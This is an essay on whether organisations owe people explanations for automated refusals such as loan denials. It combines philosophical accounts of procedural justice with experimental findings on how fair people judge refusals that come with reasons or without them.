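LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, who worked in Thibaut and Walker's research programme, argued in *Procedure* that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only after considering how participants perceive them. A democracy can consider these perceptions without assuming they are correct. People can feel well treated when they are not, so a duty to explain also needs a moral argument.

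The best-known philosophical account of procedural justice comes from John Rawls, who sorted procedures by how they relate to a fair result. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for what result would be fair, and a procedure that guarantees it. Rawls's example is a cake to be shared equally. If whoever cuts it takes the last piece, that person will cut it evenly. Imperfect procedural justice also has an independent standard, but no procedure is guaranteed to meet it. A criminal trial should convict all and only the guilty, but even a well-run trial sometimes fails to do so. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. When people freely make a series of fair bets, whatever each person ends up with is fair because of how they got it.

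Lending looks most like a trial, at least if the right result is to lend to those who would repay. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) points out that this view supports people who see no need for explanations. If a procedure is just when it gets the right result often enough, an opaque model that makes few mistakes is more just than a transparent one that makes many.

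Buijsman replies partly on these critics' own terms. Models often advise people who then decide, and accurate advice doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. In an experiment he cites, by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 percent of the time without help and 53.9 percent with advice from a system that was right 86 percent of the time, because they usually stuck to their own answer when the system's answer differed. Better explanations might help people judge when to trust such a system. Common explanation techniques have so far made little difference, although a few explanations designed for a specific task have helped. But even if explanations worked well, this argument would support giving them to the loan officer. The refused applicant would have no claim to one unless it improved the lender's results.

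Such a claim requires valuing something in the procedure besides its results. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw did this in the 1980s with an account of due process based on dignity. He started from the ordinary thought that losing is different from being treated unfairly. A process can damage people's self-respect when they cannot understand it or take part in it. Mashaw counted transparency, rationality and participation among the values that a process should respect.

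In the events behind *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a US Supreme Court case about welfare, John Kelly went to a New York welfare centre on January 8 and January 16, 1968, to ask his caseworker for an explanation. The caseworker refused to see him both times. Someone who cares about dignity could say that the city owed him an answer even if it had been entirely right about his benefits.

The philosophers Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie agree that "procedural justice requires more than the use of reliable procedures", in a passage that Buijsman quotes. They think a court should let defendants speak and present evidence even when it could reach the right result without hearing from them. They also think people's perceptions of fairness should be taken seriously. Their account is relational, meaning it focuses on how a procedure affects people's standing with one another. It is the philosophical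 account closest to Lind and Tyler's theory.

Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, compare what these traditions imply for people who want to challenge a court's use of AI. On a utilitarian account, a challenge is valuable because it can correct errors. On a dignity-based account, letting people challenge the system respects them as rational, autonomous agents, and on a relational account it respects them as social beings. The difference could affect what a lender has to write. A complete and accurate statement of reasons might satisfy the demand for rational respect even if it was cold and hard to follow. A relational theorist would also ask whether the person receiving it could understand and use it. Metikoš and Van Domselaar suggest that the relational approach may protect people best, because it takes into account whether a right to an explanation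 works in practice.

### An argument from respect

These accounts of dignity and standing suggest an argument for a duty to explain, which runs as follows.

1. The decision subject can understand reasons, weigh them and act on them.
2. Anyone who does something serious to such a person should respect this ability by engaging with it, and should not merely manage the person's behaviour.
3. A person who gets a serious refusal without reasons cannot tell whether it was arbitrary.
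4. An organisation that knowingly leaves someone in this position, when it could easily do otherwise, does not respect the person's ability to reason.
5. The organisation therefore owes the person reasons for the decision, unless giving them would cost too much.
6. Invented reasons would only manage the person, so the organisation must give the reasons on which it acted.

Most disagreement is likely to be over step 4. A critic can accept that respect forbids arbitrary decisions but deny that it requires anyone to prove that a decision wasn't arbitrary. On this view, if the lender had good reasons, it treated the applicant properly, and the applicant's doubts are unfortunate but not the lender's fault.

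Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, replies that social relations consist partly of how people understand them. Someone who cannot tell whether a powerful institution is treating them as an equal therefore lacks equal standing, even if the institution follows all the right rules in private. This seems too strong as a general claim. A shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price treats a suspicious customer as an equal, even if the customer cannot check what others pay. The claim is more plausible in the situation Lazar has in mind, where one side has power over the other and the other can do nothing in return.

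Step 2 also needs a limit, because people often make serious decisions about one another without owing reasons. Someone who turns down a marriage proposal, for example, hardly owes a full explanation. Lazar makes an exception for decisions that are rightly a person's own, such as whom to love or whether to give a gift. A lender could claim the same exception for decisions about its money. The best reply is probably that companies take on some burden of justification when the stakes for other people are high enough, as Barocas and his coauthors argued about employers and lenders.

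### A correct refusal with nothing to be done

The argument is easiest to test on a case where an explanation would be useless. Suppose the applicant once went bankrupt, and the lender never lends to anyone who has. The lender is right that this applicant would have defaulted. It hears no appeals, and the applicant cannot undo the bankruptcy.

It is surprisingly hard to find a case where an explanation would be useless to the applicant. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of a health insurer that refuses someone because of an existing illness. The person can't change the illness but can look for another insurer or vote for a different health system. Similarly, the bankrupt applicant could stop applying to lenders with the same rule. So suppose the applicant has also decided never to borrow again and has no interest in changing the law. The empowerment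 rationale then seems to require no explanation. Accountability does not require a letter to the applicant either, since a regulator can inspect the lender's rule without one.

Under the numbered argument, the lender still owes the applicant an explanation. The refusal was right, but for all the applicant knows, it was a clerical error or a whim. The lender could explain it in two sentences, one about the bankruptcy and one about why it counts. It would not have to send the formula, because this applicant could understand the refusal without it.

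An explanation may matter even to a person who can do nothing with it, though a sceptic would disagree. If two lenders correctly refuse the same applicant, and one gives its reason while the other replies that it does not discuss its decisions, many people would think the second lender had behaved worse, although the applicant's money and prospects are the same in both cases. They may be reacting to the misconduct that organisations usually have in mind to conceal when they hide their reasons, and it is hard to remove that suspicion from the example.

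If the second lender did wrong, it was probably a fairly small wrong. That fits a duty to give a short explanation that is easy to provide. It would be much harder to argue from such a small wrong that a lender should replace an accurate model with a less accurate one that it can explain.

In *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, Colaner (2022) makes the larger claim that explanations are valuable in themselves because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanizing. He gives separate arguments from participation, knowledge and actualization (the fulfilment of a person's potential), and considers each sufficient on its own. A reader who thinks the bankrupt applicant has no use for participation could therefore still accept the argument from knowledge. But something can be valuable in itself, as music is, without anyone having a duty to provide it. Deriving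 a duty to explain from the value of explanations still requires a premise about what people owe one another.

### Does it matter that a machine decided?

The six steps don't mention computers, and Jongepier and Keymolen, who discuss the right to explanation mainly in medicine, think they shouldn't. They reject what they call the asymmetry thesis, the view that people have a special claim to explanations because a machine made the decision. People happily let software choose their songs and routes. If an overworked doctor calls a patient, says they have heart trouble and need surgery, and then hangs up, the patient has as much reason to complain as if a computer had sent the message.

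They also doubt that any decision is made purely by a machine. People or organisations chose the training data, set the threshold and decided to use the system, so "the computer says no" is never strictly true. A right to an explanation lets the decision subject call on those responsible to answer for the decision.

Jongepier and Keymolen derive this right from a more general one, based on people's need to know certain things to form judgments and plans for their own reasons. They compare withholding an explanation to lying, which can put a person under others' control. The right applies only when the missing knowledge matters to the person's important beliefs or goals and someone else is responsible for providing it. A driver, for example, has no right to be told about a blocked roundabout. The bankrupt applicant is a borderline case because the reason for the refusal no longer affects any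 plans but may affect how the applicant understands the past.

If they are right, a duty to explain should apply equally to a loan officer who refuses someone on a hunch, and so to serious decisions in general. Automation would still matter in practice, because people usually understand a loan officer's possible motives better than they understand a model.

Some people will object that a machine cannot show respect at all. Software may write and send a letter containing excellent reasons without anyone having thought about the person who opens it. Language models make this worry more pressing. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes how predictive AI could recommend a result by matching a case to earlier ones, and generative AI could then write reasons for an overworked official to rubber-stamp. It discusses thinking as a duty that officials may not delegate.

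Software has no attitude to the applicant, as the objection says, but neither does a printed form. The respect comes from the organisation, which can show it by making sure that the reasons in the letter are true, that a person can understand them and that someone will deal with a reply. Generated reasons are often untrue. If a model refuses the applicant and a different program then composes a plausible paragraph about financial stability, the lender has violated step 6, however warm the paragraph sounds. A loan officer who says "I refused you because of the missed payment" also comes under some pressure to treat the next applicant's missed payment the same way, and that pressure is missing when one program writes explanations for another's decisions, even if the software is good.

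### Reasons that nobody had

A deeper difficulty, which Taylor raises, is that people who ask for an explanation often want what philosophers call a reason explanation, which gives someone's own motives for acting. Suppose a lender says it refused a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The applicant may want to know why that matters. A long history might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or merely of being well off, which would be a less fair basis for the decision. To find out, the applicant needs to know why someone chose to count loan history. But an automated system does not choose things for reasons, and Taylor compares asking it for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on you.

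Taylor accepts that the system may have reasons "by proxy", because it can reflect the reasons of the company that uses it. But companies often keep those secret too. To make them available, society would have to examine institutions far more closely than it ever examined bank managers. That burden might be too great to justify a right to an explanation. Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing why.

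This argument combines two problems, that the reasons may be secret and that they may not exist. If a company is hiding its reasons, it could disclose them. Jongepier and Keymolen would tell the applicant to ask the company instead of examining the model. That would work for the invented formula, since people chose its 30-point penalty and could say why.

Decisions made by a learned model are harder to explain because nobody decided how much a missed payment should count, so nobody has a reason for the weight it gets. The lender does have a reason for using the model, perhaps that it predicted defaults better than the alternatives. If its explanation techniques are good enough, it can also report which facts made the difference in this case. The lender could then honestly say, "We use whatever predicts default best, and in your case that was mainly the missed payment." This falls short of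 what a thoughtful loan officer could say, because no one judged that this applicant's missed payment was a good reason to refuse the loan. Whether the lender's answer is enough depends on whether respect for the applicant requires a reason for the policy or a reason about the applicant.

Judging systems by outcomes would not fill this gap. Taylor lists transparency, fairness, autonomy and the prevention of social harm as the main motives for wanting explanations, but does not list respect for the individual, and admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve the listed motives. Statistics about a lender's refusals could expose discrimination, but the bankrupt applicant would still have no explanation from the lender.

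Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, think that claiming a right to explanations goes too far. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to secure something important, such as catching an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. This objection is strong against someone who values explanations for what they achieve, but weaker against the argument from respect, according to which every serious refusal without reasons involves some wrong, however small. A defender of that argument still has to explain why even a small wrong should give rise to something as weighty as a right.

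### Who is owed what

Lazar gives the duty to explain more weight by treating it as political. AI systems let a few people shape the options and prospects of many others, who have no comparable power over them. Good results aren't enough to justify such power. The people who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it, which usually comes from being authorised by the people subject to it. Lazar argues that neither requirement can be met in secret.

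His example is a town that uses a computer to appoint 1,000 litter constables at random, tells only the constables, and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a resident to pick up rubbish. The constable cannot prove the appointment, and the resident seems to have no reason to obey. The town tried to give the constables authority and failed, because nobody else could know they had it.

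Lazar thinks powerful institutions owe explanations primarily to the wider political community, but also to the people whose freedom they restrict, including decision subjects. Institutions must be able to explain their decisions, or the system behind them, well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to tell whether they are using their power properly, but they need not explain every decision as they make it. Lazar says that when an institution reaches the right result illegitimately, the individual may have no valid complaint, while everyone else clearly does. On this view, the bankrupt applicant might have only a weak personal claim to an explanation. The public would have a stronger claim to an explanation of the lender's bankruptcy rule, if the lender's power is of the kind that needs authorisation.

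Other accounts start from the interests of the decision subject. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to pursue and defend their own interests within a system of rules. Huang and Grote (2026) report in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that Dishaw finds this interest insufficient and looks for something more basic, as do Grant and his coauthors. One possible reason is that the bankrupt applicant, with nothing left to advocate for, would have no claim to an explanation based on self-advocacy, at least in this case.

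Dishaw proposes a right to justification. Huang and Grote think justification depends on whether the model as a whole is defensible, which experts can check on everyone's behalf. They note that Dishaw instead thinks a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision. A lender could not meet that demand by proving that its model is usually right. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, also put justification first, and argue that a system serves procedural fairness better by helping people understand why a decision is correct than by being transparent. But a respectable justification can hide the real motive, as it might for the employer who hired only from one affluent neighbourhood. Step 6 rules that out, so a right to justification would have to require faithfulness.

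Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe decision subjects duties of consideration, which concern what decision-makers know and do before anyone writes to the applicant. Using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, which is a strong objection to opaque systems. The duties are relevant to the complaint that nobody thought about the person. A lender that cannot tell what its model responded to may be unable to say whether it gave the applicant proper consideration, and a well-written letter afterwards cannot supply consideration that was missing when it decided. But if respect lies in the consideration itself, a lender that considered the bankrupt applicant carefully and then said nothing may have done most of what it owed.

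## Do explanations make automated decisions seem fairer?

If a lender considers an application carefully but refuses it without giving reasons, the applicant will probably feel badly treated, because they saw none of that care. If explaining is part of treating people fairly, and people notice how others treat them, they should rate a refusal with reasons as fairer than the same refusal without them, even when they can do nothing with the reasons.

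The last condition matters because anyone who values explanations for the help they give would also expect a useful explanation to be well received and a useless one to make no difference. Most experiments have tested only whether explanations raise people's ratings of refusals, and even that is hard to establish.

### Comparing styles of explanation

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reported an early set of experiments using invented cases in which a computer turned someone down and gave an explanation in one of four styles. The first listed how much each fact about the person had affected the decision. The second stated how far each fact would have to change to reverse it. The third gave statistics for people of the same age, sex or occupation, and the fourth described the most similar past case. In an example of the fourth style, an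 insurer refuses a driver called Sarah its cheapest rate and tells her about Claire, a customer with a similar record who had an accident the following year.

In an online study, 325 people, split into five groups of 65, each read 12 cases. Four groups saw one style of explanation each, and the fifth saw no explanations. Everyone then rated, on five-point scales, whether they understood the process, whether it was fair, whether it used appropriate factors, and whether the person deserved the result. The style of explanation generally made little difference. Ratings of how fair the process was differed significantly only for loans, and that difference was barely significant (p = 0.046).

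Another 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same person, each explaining the decision in a different style. This time the style clearly mattered, and people rated explanations that cited a past case, like the one about Claire, as less fair than those that stated what would have to change. In interviews with 19 people, one participant had objected that a past employee's poor performance did not mean the present candidate would do badly too.

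An explanation can therefore make a decision seem less fair by revealing a basis that people reject, and it should do so if the basis is bad. The prediction that reasons raise perceived fairness should be limited to reasons that people can accept as relevant.

These experiments don't settle whether explaining a decision is better than giving no explanation, because the main statistical tests appear to compare the four styles with one another and leave out the group that saw no explanations. In practice, refused applicants usually get one explanation at a time, although someone shopping around for a mortgage might get several.

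### Explaining, appealing and supervising

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) later tested explanations alongside human oversight and the chance to appeal. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, they asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank's system rejects. The story had 24 versions, covering every combination of four details. Some participants read that Kim received an explanation of how much each fact had counted and what would have reversed the decision, while others saw only the list of facts the bank had asked for. The system either worked alone or passed a case to an employee when it was unsure. Kim had no appeal, could object and add information, or could ask a person to decide afresh. The loan was for either a house or a holiday.

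Participants rated informational fairness and procedural fairness with separate sets of questions. Explanations strongly affected the informational ratings, accounting for about 22 percent of the variation left after removing the effects of the other factors. By the same measure, the chance to contest the decision accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in the procedural ratings. Human oversight had no detectable effect on the procedural ratings, and the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one.

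The effect of explanations is less impressive than it looks, because the informational questions asked whether Kim had received thorough, reasonable, tailored and understandable information. People who had just read an explanation were bound to agree more than people who hadn't. Their answers show they noticed the explanation, but are only indirect evidence that they thought the bank had behaved better. The effect of appeals came largely from a question about whether Kim could get the decision corrected, a result Yurrita and colleagues call "somewhat unsurprising".

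A single question about overall fairness avoids some of this overlap. Ratings of procedural and informational fairness both predicted the answers, but a one-point rise in procedural fairness went with a rise of 0.87 points in overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness. If a bank could make only one improvement, these figures would be a reason to choose an appeal over an explanation. However, even with an appeal, people did not think Kim had much of a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, that rating rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the type of appeal.

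Participants who read the explanation did think the bank's procedure treated customers more consistently, though Yurrita and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. Perhaps people who see a list of weights assume that the bank applies the same weights to everyone.

### Refusals from German authorities

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), a discussion paper from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, asked more directly whether reasons make a refusal seem fair. The 4,250 participants matched the German population aged 18 to 69 in age, gender and education. Each read three stories in which an authority refuses a request. An asylum seeker wants to move from a reception centre in Cologne to one in Hamburg, where his sister lives. A mother wants a place for her daughter at one of three bilingual daycare centres near home.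 A graduate applies for a master's degree in psychology.

Half the participants read a letter signed by an official named Meyer. The other half read an unsigned letter stating that the decision was fully automated. Henning and Langenbach also varied the reasons given. Some letters contained only the refusal, and some added that it followed the "applicable regulations". Others gave the specific rule, for example that family reunification covers only spouses and minor children.

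The fullest letters gave the rule and then applied it to the person. One version told M that he did not qualify because he had no such relative in Hamburg. Another told him that the authority would have agreed if his wife or child had lived there instead of his sister. A letter with only the rule is roughly a logic explanation, and the fullest letters add an outcome explanation.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the person, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table shows how many points higher each kind of letter scored than a letter that only stated the refusal.

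| What the letter added | Official decided | Machine decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reference to the regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The rule and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The rule and why this person did not qualify | 0.82 | 1.22 |

When the letters gave no reasons, people rated the machine's refusals more than half a point below Meyer's. Individual reasons reduced this gap to about 0.2 points. The gap was less than 0.1 for the university, but in the daycare story people still rated the machine 0.26 or 0.36 points lower, depending on the type of explanation. A machine's refusal with individual reasons scored about 3.8, clearly higher than the 3.2 for Meyer's refusal without reasons. Both scores were below 4, the middle of the scale, so refusals with reasons seemed less unfair but still not fair.

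Individual reasons increased perceived fairness more for the machine's decision than for Meyer's. This may be because people assume that an official who signs a letter has thought about the case but don't assume the same of a machine, so evidence that the decision fits the case makes more difference when a machine decides. Henning and Langenbach did not test this explanation.

Selbst and Barocas complained that the inherent value of explanation gives little guidance about what type of explanation to provide. These results offer some guidance, at least about what people respond to. Participants cared more about seeing the rule applied to the person than about seeing the rule itself. They did not always prefer more detail. When Meyer signed the letter, they rated the university's rule, which was much longer than the others, below the bare reference to regulations.

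Henning and Langenbach think the length may have overloaded readers, but other differences between the stories could also be responsible. They cite a 2016 study by René Kizilcec as evidence that explanations can reduce trust when they are too long or complicated. They also cite studies showing that more detail about the process can raise perceived fairness, including a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues on transparency and control over outcomes. Of the 134 participants in Yurrita and colleagues' study who had read Kim's explanation, 51 wanted to know still more, while 23 worried that more information would be harder to understand.

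A bigger problem is that participants barely distinguished the authority's treatment of the person from the decision itself. The two ratings correlated at 0.88, and when a machine decided, individual reasons raised both by more than a point. That makes sense, because the reasons also contained evidence about the result. A reader who learns that the graduate had 8 credits in biological psychology and needed 10 knows that the university applied its rule correctly, whereas a reader of the bare letter can't tell whether somebody made a mistake. The higher ratings may therefore come from greater confidence that the refusal was right, which people could have without thinking that the university owed the graduate an explanation.

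### Would job seekers want explanations from a system that rarely errs?

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether people value procedures for reasons other than correcting errors. If people want an appeal only because it corrects errors, they should want it more when the system makes more errors.

The participants were 1,919 job seekers in the United States, three quarters of whom said AI had evaluated them before. Each chose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems, which wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. The systems also varied randomly in who made the decision and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal, an independent bias audit and the option of a human evaluation from the start.

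Participants chose systems with an explanation 56 percent of the time and systems without one 44 percent of the time. This effect was a little under half as large as that of cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent, and about half as large as that of having a person make the final decision. Explanations mattered almost equally at every error rate. Their effect grew by only about one percentage point between the most and least accurate systems, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −1 to 3. The same was true of appeals, so Wang and colleagues conclude that a simple wish to correct errors cannot account for what applicants want.

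That conclusion is more persuasive for appeals than for explanations. A job seeker whom an employer rightly rejects can use an explanation to learn which qualification to get before applying again. This kind of help, called recourse, is just as valuable when the system makes few mistakes. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that people want explanations only to contest decisions, but they may still want them mainly for practical help.

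The wording also favoured explanations. Participants saw either "Meaningful explanation" or "No explanation given", and the first sounds good whatever the explanation contains. Wang and colleagues had registered their main hypotheses about four other features. Participants also chose the system they preferred, which may not have been the one they thought fairest.

Having a person decide had a large effect, which seems to conflict with the finding that oversight did not help Kim's bank. Wang and colleagues suggest that people care more about who decides than about who supervises. The bank's employee looked only at cases in which the system was unsure, while a person made the final decision in Wang and colleagues' hiring systems. The German results fit this explanation, since people thought better of Meyer, who made the decision himself.

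### Giving up accuracy

People who value explanations apart from their usefulness might accept a less accurate system to get them. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports seven studies with 2,475 people. They asked how important it was that someone could explain an AI system's decisions in non-technical terms, even if the system was accurate. Samples that matched the American and British populations rated this about 3.7 out of 5 on average across a wide range of AI uses. In the first study, participants rated explanations among the most important for reviewing parole cases and least important for organising photographs.

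People thought explanations were more important when the stakes were high or when a resource, such as vaccines, was scarce. A group of 261 people rated how important explanations were for systems that were right between 60 and 90 percent of the time. Their ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average never dropped below 3.7.

Nussberger and colleagues then asked people to choose between accuracy and explainability, using a slider that ran from a completely accurate system that was not at all explainable to a completely explainable system that was not at all accurate. In a study of 1,344 Americans, the average answer leaned towards accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so opinions were far from unanimous. People leaned further towards accuracy when the stakes were high, but the difference in this study was tiny.

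High stakes thus made people want explanations more but also made them more willing to give them up for accuracy. These attitudes are compatible, since a patient may care a great deal about understanding a diagnosis and still care more that it is correct. But the slider probably exaggerated the preference for accuracy, since hardly anyone would want the system at its other end. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive. A lender would face a much narrower choice, such as between 40 and 60 wrongful refusals in every 1,000 applications.

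People may make finer distinctions when they have time to discuss the matter. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors compared three systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They preferred accuracy in healthcare, but valued explainability at least as much in two scenarios outside healthcare. One reason they gave was that explanations help people learn and improve their prospects. This is an empowerment rationale, so public support for explanations is not always based on procedural justice.

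### Refusals that cost the participants nothing

In the experiments on Sarah, Kim and M, participants judged a refusal that had happened to somebody else. Wang and colleagues asked people to choose a system for themselves, but nobody's job depended on the choice. People may react less strongly to an imaginary refusal, or consider it more calmly, than someone who has just lost a house. Participants in the experiment on Kim agreed that a home loan mattered more than a holiday loan, yet this did not detectably change how fair they thought the information or the procedure was. Because neither loan was their own, this result is weak evidence about the effect of real stakes.

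Researchers have good reason to use fictional people, because people who get what they want tend to think the process was fair, which can hide the effects of other factors. Yurrita and colleagues chose a fictional customer partly to limit this problem. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, summarise an experiment by other researchers that compared five styles of explanation. Explanations improved understanding, but perceived fairness depended more on whether the result was favourable than on the style. This summary is second-hand, and the fairness finding compares styles, so it does not show how much an explanation helps someone who would otherwise get none.

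The German letters also described rules that are easy to follow and most people would find sensible. A lender using a learned model might have to report that the applicant's web browser counted against them, or that hundreds of inputs each contributed a little. Henning and Langenbach say it is still unclear how well giving reasons works when decisions are more complex or depend on correlations. The reaction to Claire's accident suggests that some honest explanations would fail to make decisions seem fairer.

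Language models could add another problem, because they can word each explanation differently. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) begins with two equally qualified job candidates, one with a stereotypically White male name and the other with a Black female name. A system rejects both but encourages only one to try again after filling a gap. The paper examines such differences in explanations but does not measure how candidates react to them. If an explanation expresses respect, these two candidates received the same decision but unequal respect. An experiment that gives everyone the same explanation would not detect this difference.

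*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people made parole decisions, with explanations meant to help them decide more fairly. Because the participants were the ones deciding, the experiment doesn't show whether a prisoner would feel better treated.

### Taking the usefulness away

Researchers could test whether people value explanations only as help or also as a form of respect by varying separately whether people receive reasons and whether they can act on them. For example, participants could actually apply for a one-off grant, and half of those rejected would receive reasons. Some people in each half could appeal or reapply, while the rest would learn that the scheme had closed permanently. If people value explanations only as help, reasons should make the decision seem fairer only to those who can appeal or reapply.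 If people also see explanations as a form of respect, reasons should make it seem fairer even to those who can't.

Reasons can reassure people that a refusal was correct, as with the graduate's 8 credits, so the researchers would also have to control for this effect. They could tell every participant beforehand that an independent reviewer had confirmed the result. A better design would keep the information the same and change who provides it. Some participants would hear the reasons from the organisation that refused them, and others would get identical text from a consumer group that had obtained the file. Any difference in their ratings would then come from whether the organisation itself had told them.

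Lind, Kanfer and Earley did something similar for voice in 1990, when they let students comment on a target that the experimenter had already set. Yurrita and colleagues came fairly close to this for explanations in their experiment with Kim's story, because they varied explanations and appeals independently. They found no sign that the two interacted in the ratings of procedural fairness. Without an appeal, Kim couldn't use the explanation to contest the decision, but could still use it in a new application, because it always stated what would have reversed the decision.

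Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, make nearly the opposite complaint, that most studies treat explanations as ends in themselves when researchers should study them together with people's ability to contest decisions. They also call for what amounts to a development explanation, which neither Kim nor M received. Their advice suits research on empowerment, but a test of whether explanations have inherent value has to include some people who cannot contest decisions.

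The letters to M and the mother hint that people were not judging explanations by their practical value, although Henning and Langenbach did not design them to test this. M's letter told him that he could have moved if his wife or child, rather than his sister, had lived in Hamburg, which he can hardly act on. People rated this letter 0.80 points fairer than a bare refusal, the largest rise for any letter in his story. The mother's equivalent letter was more useful, since it told her that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away. People rated it less fair than the letter that said only that her chosen centres were full. However, M's letter might still have practical value if it saves him a pointless second application, and the mother's might have seemed less fair because it sounded as if the authority were blaming her.

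## Is it enough that people feel fairly treated?

A lender could use those experiments to write refusals that people resent less, without changing its decisions or asking whether they were right. This is the main weakness of basing a duty to explain on Tyler's findings. They show what makes people accept decisions, and a lender can do some of those things without treating anyone fairly. If people accepted an empty letter as readily as an honest one, the findings would give the lender no reason to write the honest one.

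### Acceptance on the cheap

Perceived fairness affects what people do as well as how they feel. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of three decades of this research, cites a study of lawsuits that American federal courts sent to arbitration. The parties could reject the arbitrator's award and insist on a trial. Their choice was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (0.47 on a standardised scale) than with the size of the award (0.20).

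MacCoun worries that authorities can exploit this by using respectful treatment to distract people from unfair results. In one case that a collaborator watched, the lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that the client would refuse it because she wanted a judge to hear her. So the judge dressed for a trial, took her to an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then accepted the settlement. An insurance executive asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims. MacCoun compares such tactics to what the sociologist Erving Goffman called "cooling the mark out", in which con artists help a victim accept the loss and go home quietly.

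A milder example is the students who commented on a work target after the experimenter had set it. MacCoun notes that commenting made them feel more in control as well as more fairly treated, even though the experimenter had told them the decision was final. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, likewise conclude that having a say makes people think they will get what they want. So part of what looks like a wish for recognition may be a mistaken belief about influence. Lind and his colleagues themselves warned that people could come to think a patently unfair procedure was fair.

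Tyler's reply is that his research takes no position on whether people ought to be satisfied with legal authorities. That seems right as a defence of the research, but anyone who wants to derive a duty from it therefore needs a further argument. Theorists such as Lawrence Solum and Denise Meyerson define procedural justice by what people are owed, and by that kind of definition, the plaintiff's satisfaction doesn't settle whether the judge treated her fairly. If she was owed a hearing that could affect the terms, she did not get one. One could answer that she remained free to refuse the settlement and that the judge did her a kindness by listening. A lot depends on whether she understood that nothing she said from the witness chair would count as evidence.

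If procedural justice is defined by what people are owed, surveys cannot establish what a fair procedure includes. MacCoun suggests that researchers can still check whether people's beliefs about a procedure match how it works, without first deciding what is just. For example, they could ask refused loan applicants why they think the lender turned them down, and compare the answers with the factors that led the model to refuse them. If a refusal letter leaves most readers believing the wrong reason, it has misled them, even if they thought it was fair.

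### Because I have to make copies

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known evidence that empty reasons can persuade people. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard "because I'm in a rush", and a third group heard "because I have to make copies", which is no reason, since everyone at a copier has to make copies. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and as large if the experimenter had more.

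| Share who agreed | Small favour | Large favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reason | 60% | 24% |
| Empty reason | 93% | 24% |
| Real reason | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the form of a request, and attend to its content when agreeing takes some effort.

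The study is much more famous than its data justify. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. With the empty reason, 14 people out of 15 agreed instead of 9. The apparent difference between small and large favours is 33 percentage points with a standard error of 19, so chance could easily account for it. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication with different wording, Folkes failed to reproduce the result and found that people did attend to the content of reasons. They agreed less often when the person asking said "because I don't want to wait" than when the person claimed to feel sick. Langer and her colleagues answered that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one popular books repeat.

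If the pattern is real, it should reassure people who worry that empty letters will placate refused loan applicants, because losing a mortgage is closer to the large favour. But the comparison is loose, because the people at the copier could say no, while a refused applicant can only decide whether to complain. Complaining takes effort, so an empty letter might still keep someone from complaining even if they care a great deal about the loan.

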